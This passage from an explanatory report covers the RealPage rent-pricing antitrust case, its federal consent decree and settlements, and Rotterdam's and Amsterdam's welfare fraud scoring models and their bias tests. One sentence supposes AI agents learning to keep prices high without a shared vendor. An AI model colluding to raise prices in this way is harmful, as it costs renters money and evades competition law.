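The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim tried to deal with these problems in a 2024 paper. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026), which reviews the research, calls theirs the most rigorous study. Calder-Wang and Kim collected by hand the dates when landlords adopted pricing software and matched them to market-rate apartment buildings between 2005 and 2019. Buildings with the software raised and lowered rents faster as demand changed. They then tested whether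 landlords using the same software set markups more like competitors or like owners maximizing their combined profit, as Alder and Birch do at $1,600. The markups fitted the second pattern better. Average rents would be about 4% higher in a market where every landlord used the software than in one where none did, or $60 a month on a rent of $1,500.

In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that renters in buildings using pricing algorithms paid about $70 a month extra on average, a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. The council based this on an economic model of how far landlords could raise rents by pricing together, and did not track buildings before and after they adopted the software. The estimate indicates the scale of the possible harm, but it is not an independent check on Calder-Wang and Kim's result because it builds on the same line of research.

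The 2026 review describes a consensus that the software raises rents above competitive levels, though it notes that studies disagree about how much and how. "Consensus" is a strong word for a handful of studies. The direction of the effect looks fairly well supported, but its size is less certain.

The 4% figure compares full adoption with none, and real markets fall in between. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to the Charlotte station WSOC-TV, so the effect there would presumably be smaller. The test of markups also depends on an estimate of how readily renters move between buildings. If renters are less willing to move than the economists assumed, landlords who compete honestly will have high markups too.

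The study also ends in 2019, before the steep rent increases of 2021 and 2022 and before RealPage changed its products. Landlords who licensed AIRM or YieldStar got the pooled data and the shared pricing rules together, so comparing buildings with and without the software cannot easily show which of the two raised rents. The difference matters for the federal settlement, which removes much of the data but leaves most of the rules.

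### RealPage's reply

RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects". The explanation in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* is that nonpublic rents were usually lower than advertised ones. This is the second version of the Birch example, and it is plausible because a program that knew only the advertised rents would tend to recommend rents that were too high.

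Calder-Wang and Kim's results also partly support RealPage. The American Antitrust Institute cites their finding that rents fell faster in weak markets where more landlords used the software. Quick rent cuts in a downturn benefit renters by filling apartments that would otherwise stand empty.

But the guardrails are hard to reconcile with this defense. If the main benefit of the data was to correct rents that were too high, RealPage had little reason to build a floor that blocked decreases and a ceiling that let increases through. The company has never admitted wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether the complaint described the guardrails correctly. Still, the settlement includes a specific remedy for this imbalance, so the department evidently took the imbalance seriously.

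RealPage also argues that landlords make their own decisions. A similar argument helped CoreLogic in the CrimSAFE appeal, which was decided on proximate cause. The argument is weaker in antitrust because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids the agreement itself. Landlords who agree to start from the same recommended price may therefore break the law even if they later depart from it. Federal agencies argued for this reading in court, according to *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), a summary by the US law firm Arnold & Porter.

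A recommendation can also affect the rent when a landlord rejects it. If the program recommends $1,600 and a manager who would have charged $1,500 sets the rent at $1,570, her decision is recorded as a rejection even though the recommendation raised the rent by $70. The American Antitrust Institute therefore wants regulators to focus more on the gap between recommended and final rents and less on how often landlords click "accept".

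### The federal case

On August 23, 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in federal court in North Carolina. On January 7, 2025, they added six large landlords as defendants: Greystar, Camden, Cortland, LivCor, Willow Bridge, and Cushman & Wakefield with its subsidiary Pinnacle. The Biden administration brought the case and the Trump administration continued it.

The complaint had three theories. The first was that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential information. Under this theory, it was enough that each landlord supplied its leases and received recommendations based on the others' leases, and that together the landlords had enough of the market to harm renters, even if they had not agreed on a price.

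The second theory was that each landlord had agreed with RealPage to use software that aligned competitors' pricing. The department said both sides understood this and quoted their phrase "a rising tide rises all ships". RealPage also held meetings where competing landlords discussed market trends and pricing strategy. This theory does not depend on the data alone, since landlords could align their rents by following the same rules about floors, ceilings and occupancy.

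In its third theory, the department alleged that RealPage's huge store of landlords' data kept out competing software companies that did not collect such data. It brought this claim under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolizing a market.

The Justice Department settled with RealPage on November 24, 2025, before trial. The company paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. Under the Tunney Act, the public has 60 days to comment on a federal antitrust settlement, and a judge must then find that it is in the public interest. RealPage agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on May 18, 2026, and Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reported it the next day.

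The approval did not end the states' claims against RealPage. WSOC-TV confirmed with North Carolina's attorney general that the state's case was still active. RealPage argued that the federal settlement had made the states' claims moot, and the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

### What the decree requires

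The consent decree lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. Its main terms follow the steps the software takes to produce a rent.

| Step | What the government alleged | What the decree requires |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a price | The program used competitors' nonpublic data | Only the owner's own nonpublic data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | RealPage used current confidential leases | Nonpublic data must be at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
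| Geography in the models | Pooled data informed local rents | State level at the narrowest for the three existing models, national level for new ones |
| Floors and ceilings | Rents could go above the ceiling but not below the floor | The same percentage of movement in both directions, set by the landlord |
| Accepting the recommendation | RealPage pressed landlords to accept | No obstacles to overriding it and no rewards for accepting; each landlord sets its own automatic acceptance |
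| Contact between landlords | Competitors discussed prices at RealPage's meetings | No discussion of pricing strategies or of trends drawn from nonpublic data |

The decree treats lease data as inactive once they are 16 months old, a few months more than the rule on age requires. The department expects this to exclude virtually every lease still in force. The most common US lease runs 12 months, and only about 7% run longer.

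RealPage also cannot train its models on rents, except for AI Supply II, which needs the renewal rent to predict whether a tenant will accept it. The geographic limits exist because renters choose among buildings in one metropolitan area. The department reasoned that a model that distinguishes only between states, such as Texas and Ohio, is unlikely to help landlords coordinate in Dallas.

The ban on using competitors' data when the program produces a price has two exceptions. One covers a new building whose owner has no comparable property. RealPage may use another owner's records for it, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not use the same records for two competing buildings. The other allows limited use of market surveys from before September 30, 2024. RealPage may not conduct new surveys for its pricing software.

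The department chooses a monitor, paid by RealPage, who reports each year for three years, with a possible extension of up to 18 months. Government staff can also inspect the software's code. If the department decides within five years that the decree has not fixed the problem, it can ask the court for further remedies.

### Coordination from public data

The American Antitrust Institute accepts that the decree is a step forward, but argues that RealPage can still do much of what the complaint described. Its main argument is that competitors can coordinate by following shared pricing rules even if they share no data. In its example, RealPage tells every landlord in a city to raise rents by 20%. A landlord who knows that its competitors are getting similar advice could safely raise its own rents by 10%. Rents would then be higher than under competition, even though nobody had used confidential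 lease data.

RealPage can also use up-to-date local data if the public can readily get them. Advertised rents and figures on vacancies and new construction are public, and the property website Zillow publishes monthly local trends. The institute doubts that having to use year-old confidential data will restrict RealPage much, since it can combine them with sources like these. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, called the settlement "a total farce" in Common Dreams and argued that fixing prices from public data is still price fixing.

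Under the decree, the revised program can still use the advertised rents, which are $1,600 at both Alder and Birch, and it may recommend that both stay there. But it no longer has data on whether Birch is giving away a free month. Birch can again undercut Alder without being noticed, which makes the higher rent harder to sustain. Removing the data therefore probably weakens coordination even if the program's rules stay the same. How much is unclear, because the studies of rents could not separate the effects of the data from those of the rules.

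The institute also found two possible loopholes in the wording. The decree bars the program from using data from an "Unaffiliated Property", meaning one with a different owner from the "Subject Property". If the Subject Property is the building the program is pricing, the program cannot use any other owner's data. If the term covers every building that uses the software, the ban applies only to buildings that do not use it, and RealPage could keep pooling its customers' leases.

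The institute thought the first reading was better, and a court would probably agree. The department's statement describes a price based solely on an owner's own nonpublic data or on public data, and RealPage agreed that a judge may interpret the terms in light of their purpose. But the institute had reason to worry about unclear wording, because the department spent years trying to enforce its 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster, whose terms it had thought were unambiguous.

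The second loophole looks more serious. A landlord may enter information it has learned about its competitors, and the institute reads the decree as allowing the program to use it for that landlord's own recommendations. In a city with a few large landlords, one of them could collect the others' plans and enter them all. RealPage must tell landlords that it does not want such information and cannot pass it on to others. Landlords who swap confidential rents may be breaking the antitrust laws, but the government could act only if it learned of the exchange.

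RealPage told customers that the settlement formalized modifications that were "already made or planned" and that there would be no disruption, though it has an incentive to say that little had to change. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) also refers to "already-implemented changes". In 2024, after the lawsuits had begun, the company let customers remove nonpublic data from the calculation of recommended rents.

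This is reassuring for landlords, but it does not show that the decree has no effect. RealPage could have reversed voluntary changes, but violating the decree would risk contempt of court. It also had a reason to make the changes before settling, since the government was suing it over the old version. A more troubling possibility is that the changes did little harm to RealPage's business because shared rules matter more to landlords than shared data. The institute raises this when it asks why the company would accept limits that should make its forecasts worse.

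The department received eight public comments and stood by the settlement in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the department told the court the terms fully resolved the issues. The judge's approval is little further evidence of that, because courts reviewing these settlements ask only whether the terms are within the range of the public interest and leave most of the judgment to the government.

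The institute had asked the department to track rents in the affected cities and reopen the case if they stayed too high. The monitor's main duties concern RealPage's data, product features and meetings, so RealPage could pass every inspection while rents stayed above the competitive level. The department would have to check for that itself.

### The landlords' decrees

By September 2026 the department had filed settlements with at least five of the six landlords.

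| Landlord | Proposed federal decree | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cortland | January 7, 2025 | Department answered public comments in May 2025 |
| Greystar | August 8, 2025 | Court entered it on March 2, 2026 |
| LivCor | December 23, 2025 | Separate settlement with nine states in June 2026 |
| Willow Bridge | July 6, 2026 | Company agreed to comply from the date of filing |
| Pinnacle | September 4, 2026 | Company agreed to comply from the date of filing |

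Greystar matters most because of its size. It manages more than 820,000 rental units and agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) resolved the federal claims against it. LivCor also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, as MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reported. Greystar's payment is a one-time sum of less than $9 for each unit it manages, so the restrictions on how the company sets rents are likely to matter more.

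Some of the landlords' settlement terms are stricter than RealPage's. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 units, may not choose outside software whose algorithm was trained on other landlords' data, however old, or use software with a rent floor based on competitors' rents.

Willow Bridge is also barred from pooling its own clients' data. Property managers often run buildings for several owners, who may compete with each other. Without this rule, a manager could use its own software to give those owners the same shared view of the market that RealPage's software did. Willow Bridge has such a program, called RaMI, and the department can inspect its code.

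The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle describes similar limits on outside software. Neither company may agree with a competing manager on which program to use or attend RealPage's user meetings. Certain Pinnacle employees must swear each year that they have not broken these rules. If either company uses an outside program, a monitor will oversee it unless the vendor certifies that the program meets the decree's conditions.

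### The tenants' settlements

Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers soon after ProPublica's 2022 article, and a federal court in Nashville handled the combined class action. In antitrust cases like this one, courts treat a naked agreement among competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that prices rose. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefits.

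In December 2023 Judge Waverly Crenshaw let the apartment tenants' claims go ahead. He gave weight to the allegation that each landlord had given RealPage its confidential data knowing that its competitors were doing the same. But he applied the rule of reason, so the tenants would have to show harm to competition in actual rental markets. That would have required a long dispute between economists over questions the rent studies leave open.

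The tenants settled their class action for a total of $359,925,000, according to the case's official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The class covers anyone who paid rent between October 18, 2018 and November 21, 2025 at a property with a license for LRO, YieldStar or AIRM. The settling companies deny all wrongdoing but agreed to change some of their practices. The court approved the settlements, according to an October 15, 2026 filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

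The settlement sum is less than a tenth of what the White House economists estimated pricing algorithms cost renters in 2023 alone, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same renters. The tenants gave up the chance of triple damages to avoid the risk of losing at trial, so the settlement is weak evidence of whether the software raised rents by a lot or a little.

Renters outside the settlement cannot rely on the federal decree to prove their case, because it has no automatic weight as evidence in private lawsuits. Governments outside the federal case have brought their own claims. In September, *D.C. Landlords to Pay $9.3 Million to Settle Rent-Price Collusion Case* (Brown, 2026) reported that two landlords in the District of Columbia had agreed to pay that amount.

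### The Las Vegas hotels

Tenants may struggle to win claims against landlords who share software but not confidential data, as a case about hotel rooms suggests. Guests accused several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip of inflating room rates by licensing the same pricing software from Cendyn. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025), a federal court in Nevada rejected the claim that the hotels had conspired with each other to follow the software's prices, and the claim that each hotel's separate license with Cendyn unreasonably restrained trade.

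On August 15, 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, upheld the dismissal in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Judge Carlos Bea wrote that hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations. But these plaintiffs alleged that the hotels bought their licenses independently and that the software did not share one hotel's confidential information with another. The court concluded that, on those facts, competitors who separately buy the same advice have not restrained trade.

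The federal agencies had argued for a broader rule, under which competitors accepting a vendor's offer could amount to an agreement even if they never dealt with each other. The American Antitrust Institute urged the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. According to *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025), the panel had required proof that the licenses themselves caused a restraint in the market.

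*Gibson* and the RealPage case are fairly easy to reconcile, because Crenshaw relied on the landlords' exchange of confidential data through RealPage, while Bea relied on the absence of such an exchange between the hotels. The federal decree now requires RealPage to stop most of that exchange, so its revised software looks much more like Cendyn's. Since the exchange was what made RealPage most vulnerable in court, ending it may have given the company its best defense against future lawsuits.

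Under *Gibson*, a Los Angeles renter who believes that the revised software still keeps rents high would probably need more than evidence that landlords knew their competitors were using the same program. The renter would need signs that the landlords had agreed to follow the program, or proof that the licenses had kept rents high across the local market. Antitrust law offers even less protection against AI agents that learn to keep prices high without a shared vendor. Several cities have moved to ban rent-setting algorithms.

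## Welfare fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam, the two largest cities in the Netherlands, each built a model to pick out people for welfare fraud checks and gave a copy to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. The reporters could run the models and see how changing someone's age or gender affected the score. The cities were much more open about their software than SafeRent, whose score Mary Louis's lawyers never got to test on real applicants.

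Dutch cities pay social assistance under the Participation Act, which lets them decide how to check that recipients qualify. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), a privacy assessment by the city, cites rulings by the country's highest social security court. The court has accepted that a city may use risk profiles to concentrate its checks on groups where it is more likely to find errors, provided the results do not discriminate. Dutch equal treatment law prohibits indirect as well as direct discrimination, so a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful because of its effects, much as under disparate impact law in the US.

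A fraud check can be hard even on someone who has done nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to interviews and visit their homes, where they reportedly go through laundry and count toothbrushes. The city has cut benefits or demanded large repayments over small errors.

### How Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a risk score to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the first version. The city took over development in 2018 and retrained the model every year. Lighthouse tested the version from 2020 and 2021.

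That version was a gradient boosting machine, a model made of many small decision trees. A tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and then gives each person a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each. The program combined the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

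The questions drew on 315 variables, including age, gender, neighborhood, past relationships, command of Dutch and contacts with the welfare office. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a story by Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED, 54 of the variables recorded caseworkers' own judgments, such as how well a person could persuade others. The program recorded one comment field as 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if it was blank, so praise for someone's motivation affected the score the same way as criticism of it. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the program used their notes.

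Rotterdam treated the top tenth of the ranking as high risk and investigated about 1,000 people a year because of their scores. These people made up as many as a third of those it checked, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), another story from the same investigation. The city chose the others at random or by theme, such as single men in one neighborhood. The model only selected people to check, and an official decided what happened to their benefits, whereas Michigan's unemployment system automatically found claimants guilty of fraud.

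### Changing one trait at a time

The reporters spent nearly two years getting what they needed. Rotterdam eventually handed over the code, the list of variables and the model file, but refused to release the training data because of privacy law. Instead, it sent a web page with charts of the data, and the page's source code turned out to contain the records themselves, without names.

The reporters first compared flag rates, meaning the share of each group that the model marked as high risk. The flag rate for parents was 1.7 times the rate for the whole data set. Like the comparison of Black and white approval rates in the invented example of the 650 cutoff, this comparison cannot show which variable produced the gap, because parents may also differ from other people in age, gender or debts.

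To isolate the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. They did the same for the other variables.

| Trait changed, with everything else kept the same | Effect on the model's output |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch, across the language variables | Flagged about 2.2 times as often |
| Dutch language requirement not met, instead of met about two years earlier | Flagged more than 1.5 times as often |
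| Woman instead of man | Flagged about 1.25 times as often |
| Youngest age instead of oldest | Average score of 0.559 instead of 0.45 |

Changing the data so that everyone had one child raised their share of the high-risk group by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap for parents therefore came from variables that tend to go with parenthood, such as a past relationship.

Small effects can add up to a high risk ranking. In the WIRED story, a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam had a rank of 16,815, and anyone above about 27,000 was at risk of investigation. Changing him to a woman raised the rank by 4,542. Having two children added 2,134, a recent breakup after a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959, which put the hypothetical woman at about 28,700. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

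Pepita Ceelie, who was 61 when she spoke to the reporters, entered her own details into their reconstruction of the system. Changing the gender from male to female raised her score from just above 0.4 to 0.5123. Her final score was 0.643, which counted as high risk. The model had selected her for a check in 2021, and investigators asked her to explain €150 that her brother had sent for her sixtieth birthday. They took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing.

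Changing one trait in these tests can create unlikely people, such as a man over 60 with a small child, though the reporters got mostly similar results from artificial data designed to resemble the real records. A more important limit is that Rotterdam withheld the outcome of each past investigation, so the reporters could show that the model flagged women more often than men, but not whether it was wrong about women more often.

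Rotterdam's evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks had found breaches in about 21% of cases, so if "accurate" refers to the share of checks that found a breach, the model's figure would be about 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". That may be a little harsh, but at that rate about two of every three people investigated would have broken no rules.

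### Why the past investigations misled the model

Rotterdam trained the model on data about 12,707 people it had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule. That share was much higher than 21% because the city had not picked most of these people at random. It investigated some because of anonymous tips and others as part of the theme checks.

Suppose neighbors' tips led investigators to 100 women, 50 of whom had broken a rule, while a random check of 100 men found 21. A model trained on these 200 cases would rate women as more than twice as risky as men, although the difference might come entirely from how the city chose whom to investigate. Lighthouse could not establish which groups such selection bias affected in Rotterdam, and the city declined to explain how it had selected the people in the data. The model's selections also went into later training data, so a mistaken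 association could grow stronger each year.

The training data also included very few people from some groups. Only 52 people were under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age had by far the largest influence on the score, and young people scored highest.

Another problem was that the city trained the model on data that gave the same label to deliberate fraud and to honest mistakes, such as failing to report a small change in income. People who struggle with Dutch are presumably more likely to misunderstand the forms. If they make more mistakes as a result, the model learns to associate poor Dutch with fraud.

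Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (2025) that the city could have found the bias by reading the model's list of variables before using it. They see the entries on motherhood, past partners and language courses as a product of old Dutch ideas about who deserves welfare. Reading the list would have raised justified concern about language, but the city would have had to run the model to learn that Turkish speakers were underrepresented in the high-risk group and that being a man could raise one person's score and lower another's.

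### Rotterdam goes back to random checks

In February 2021 the city's internal auditors called for more openness about the model and about how the city kept bias out of it, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's privacy assessment. In April, *gekleurde technologie* ("colored technology"), a report by the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that recipients invited to a check could not properly see what part the algorithm had played. It warned that low literacy could stand in for another trait, such as ethnic origin, and noted that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. A later report by the court was much milder, according to *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, an article for local officials on Gemeente.nu.

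Rotterdam's code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city told Lighthouse that it had never run it. Similar tests found that the model did flag some groups too often. The city changed the variables four times, could not remove the bias and suspended the model in 2021.

Rotterdam then began work on a replacement. According to the January 2023 privacy assessment, the new model would use an explainable technique and learn only from people the city had chosen at random, so that earlier choices about whom to investigate would not affect it. This would have fixed the selection problem, but not the confusion of mistakes with fraud. Rotterdam cancelled the new model later that year, according to a press report that council members quoted in questions to the city.

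Since then Rotterdam has chosen people at random. In 2023, 89% of these checks found that the benefit was lawful, according to a letter from Gemeente Rotterdam (2024). The other 11% found a problem, compared with 21% in the earlier random sample. The rate may have fallen partly because the city had relaxed its rules on gifts from friends and family and on adults living together. A model trained on older cases would have partly predicted breaches of rules that no longer existed.

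### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing its own system in 2019, the year the Dutch child benefits scandal broke. The national tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, many of them migrants or children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighborhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, officials wanted a system that avoided these mistakes.

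Amsterdam's Smart Check scored new welfare applications, while Rotterdam's model had scored people already receiving welfare. Normally, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to the investigations department. More than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the city. Amsterdam hoped the model would take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find more real errors among them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people in debt collection.

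Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate effect for each input and adds the effects up, so an official can see how much each input contributed to a score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, number of recorded addresses and previous benefits. It left out gender, age, nationality and postal code. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

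The model still learned from 3,400 past investigations of welfare applications. Investigators had found more than half of these applications worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. Amsterdam also admitted that its staff had applied the label "investigation worthy" subjectively.

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. But the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, called for an end to the experiment in March 2022 after several meetings, saying it infringed on citizens' fundamental rights. The council argued that processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables in response, but the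 city went ahead with the experiment.

### Four measures of a fair model

Before using the model on live applications, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also gave Lighthouse Reports counts of correct and incorrect results for each demographic group, which Rotterdam had refused to provide. The reporters could therefore measure errors as well as flag rates.

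For the original model, four common measures gave these results:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged people, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those in the group who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
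| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of everyone flagged in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam chose to measure fairness by the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants. The gap was about 70% by the false positive rate, which is probably closer to what an honest applicant cares about. By the false discovery rate, the model was worse for Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong.

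The measures give different results partly because the groups differed in the underlying data. The figures in the table imply that investigators had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. Some of that difference may reflect the investigators' bias, but fairness measures are calculated as if their judgments were correct.

### A thousand applicants and thirty frauds

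Another invented example shows how the conflict arises even with a fairly good model. A city has 1,000 applicants. Of the 400 who are parents, 20 have committed fraud, and of the 600 without children, 10 have. In each group, the model flags 80% of the people who committed fraud and 10% of those who did not.

| Group and cutoff (invented figures) | Frauds flagged | Innocent people flagged | False positive rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
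|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 16 of 20 | 38 of 380 | 10% | 70% |
| No children, same cutoff | 8 of 10 | 59 of 590 | 10% | 88% |
| No children, higher cutoff | 6 of 10 | 14 of 590 | 2.4% | 70% |

With one cutoff for everyone, the model flags 121 people, 97 of whom are innocent. It wrongly flags only 10% of innocent applicants, but there are 970 of them and just 30 fraudulent applicants, so wrong flags outnumber right ones by about four to one.

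The false positive rate is 10% for both groups, so an innocent parent is as likely to face an investigation as an innocent person without children. But a flag is less reliable for people without children, because fraud is less common among them. The city could make flags equally reliable by raising the cutoff for people without children, as in the last row. An innocent parent would then be about four times as likely to face an investigation as an innocent person without children.

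In general, if *p* is the share of a group that has committed fraud, *t* the share of those frauds that the model flags and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*]. When two groups have the same *f* and *t* but different *p*, the share of wrong flags must differ too. A city could make both measures match by letting *t* differ between the groups, but here that would mean catching only about 5 of the 20 parents who had committed fraud. Only a model that never flags an innocent person avoids this conflict.

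### Reweighting

In an early test, Amsterdam's model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The model did not use nationality or gender as an input, so other inputs must have served as proxies.

Amsterdam tried to correct the bias against non-Western applicants by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The city would give each of the 40 Western cases a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 non-Western cases a weight of 0.83, so that both groups count as 50. Among applicants who did not need investigating, the 60 Western cases would get the lower weight and the 40 non-Western cases the higher one.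 In the weighted data, half of each group needs investigating, so a proxy for nationality is much less useful to the model for predicting risk.

On the early test data, this worked for the groups the city was trying to help. The model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

However, the correction substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other people. The city had not tested for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that such bias would be hard to detect.

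### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time investigators could act on what they found.

Lighthouse found that the model flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, but investigations were about as likely to find something as before. The cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, so the model greatly overestimated how many ordinary applicants did, which a higher cutoff could have corrected.

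The bias had changed direction, which made it harder to explain. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and applicants with children more often than those without.

Before the pilot, the city had measured caseworkers' errors and found much the same pattern, as they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

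This may explain why accounts of the results differ. According to the City of Amsterdam, its final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is less favorable, but it is based on error counts supplied by the city, so it is probably the more reliable guide to the model's performance. The city's conclusion about bias was reasonable, though. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women (invented figures with a 22% gap), chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

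### Why Amsterdam stopped

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He afterwards told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with such a biased algorithm. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

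The council backed the decision in April 2024. Its members had heard about the project only in the month the city planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, had objected that the city informed the council instead of asking it to decide.

The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The savings officials projected would have covered that in under three months, so the expense was reasonable if the model had a good chance of working. IJmker and some of her colleagues thought the city might have done more good by using the money to hire people to talk to those it was trying to reach.

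### What the public could see

Smart Check also appears in the Dutch algorithm register, a government website where public bodies describe their algorithms. According to *Researchworthiness*, the register's automatic translation of Amsterdam's entry, the model used data on applicants' addresses, housing, income, assets and past benefits. An enforcement officer would first check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second officer would investigate, and another employee would make the final decision. The EU's AI Act will add a registration duty for systems that it classes as high risk.

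Amsterdam's register entry marks Smart Check as "Out of use" but still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics and better judgment than a member of staff. The city last changed the page in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the project. A resident relying on the register would learn that the project had ended but would get the wrong idea of how it had gone.

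A register entry also doesn't show what a system did to a particular person. Oran, a Rotterdam man who fought a fraud accusation for three years and won, had to ask the city for his risk scores. He learned that he was in the top 15%, but that the city had picked him in a check of single men. The register does not reliably contain the documents needed to judge a system. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, had to file freedom-of-information requests for the impact assessments and bias analyses of ten municipalities.

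Direct disclosure gave a much fuller picture, although the two cities released different things.

| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Model and code | Released after long negotiations | Released promptly on request |
| Individual records | Released by accident, without names | Withheld under privacy law |
| Results of investigations | Withheld | Totals for eight demographic comparisons |
| What reporters could test | Flag rates and the effect of each trait | Errors by group, before and after reweighting |

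Amsterdam's approach is easier to copy, because the city ran the reporters' tests on its own computers and released only the totals. But outsiders must trust those totals. Lighthouse saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### Whether fraud scoring can be fair

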